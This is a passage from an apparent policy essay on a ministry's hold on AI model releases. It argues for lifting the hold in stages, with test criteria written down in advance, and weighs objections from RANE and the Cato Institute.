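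Those who want a fixed end date can argue that it makes a pause easier to accept and forces a decision. Yudkowsky's side can answer that safety research does not progress on a fixed schedule, and that developers can wait for the pause to expire. A release hold makes waiting easy because training continues. If the ministry's hold lapsed all at once, developers could release a year of progress to the public in a single day. Lifting it in stages, one tested model and one form of access at a time, would avoid that jump.

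Opponents object even to short release limits. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the Trump administration's limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted customers first, at the administration's request, it said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". An end date answers OpenAI's objection better than RANE's, because during a 12-month hold in one country, a foreign developer that began a year behind could catch up with what that country's companies were allowed to sell. This risk gives the ministry good reason to release a product as soon as the tests support it.

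The Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that officials with approval powers would punish companies they dislike. A time limit shortens the punishment, but every renewal gives the same officials another chance to apply pressure. The ministry's file offers better protection because the ministry wrote down in January what result would open chat access in August. A company whose model had passed could show that page to a judge.
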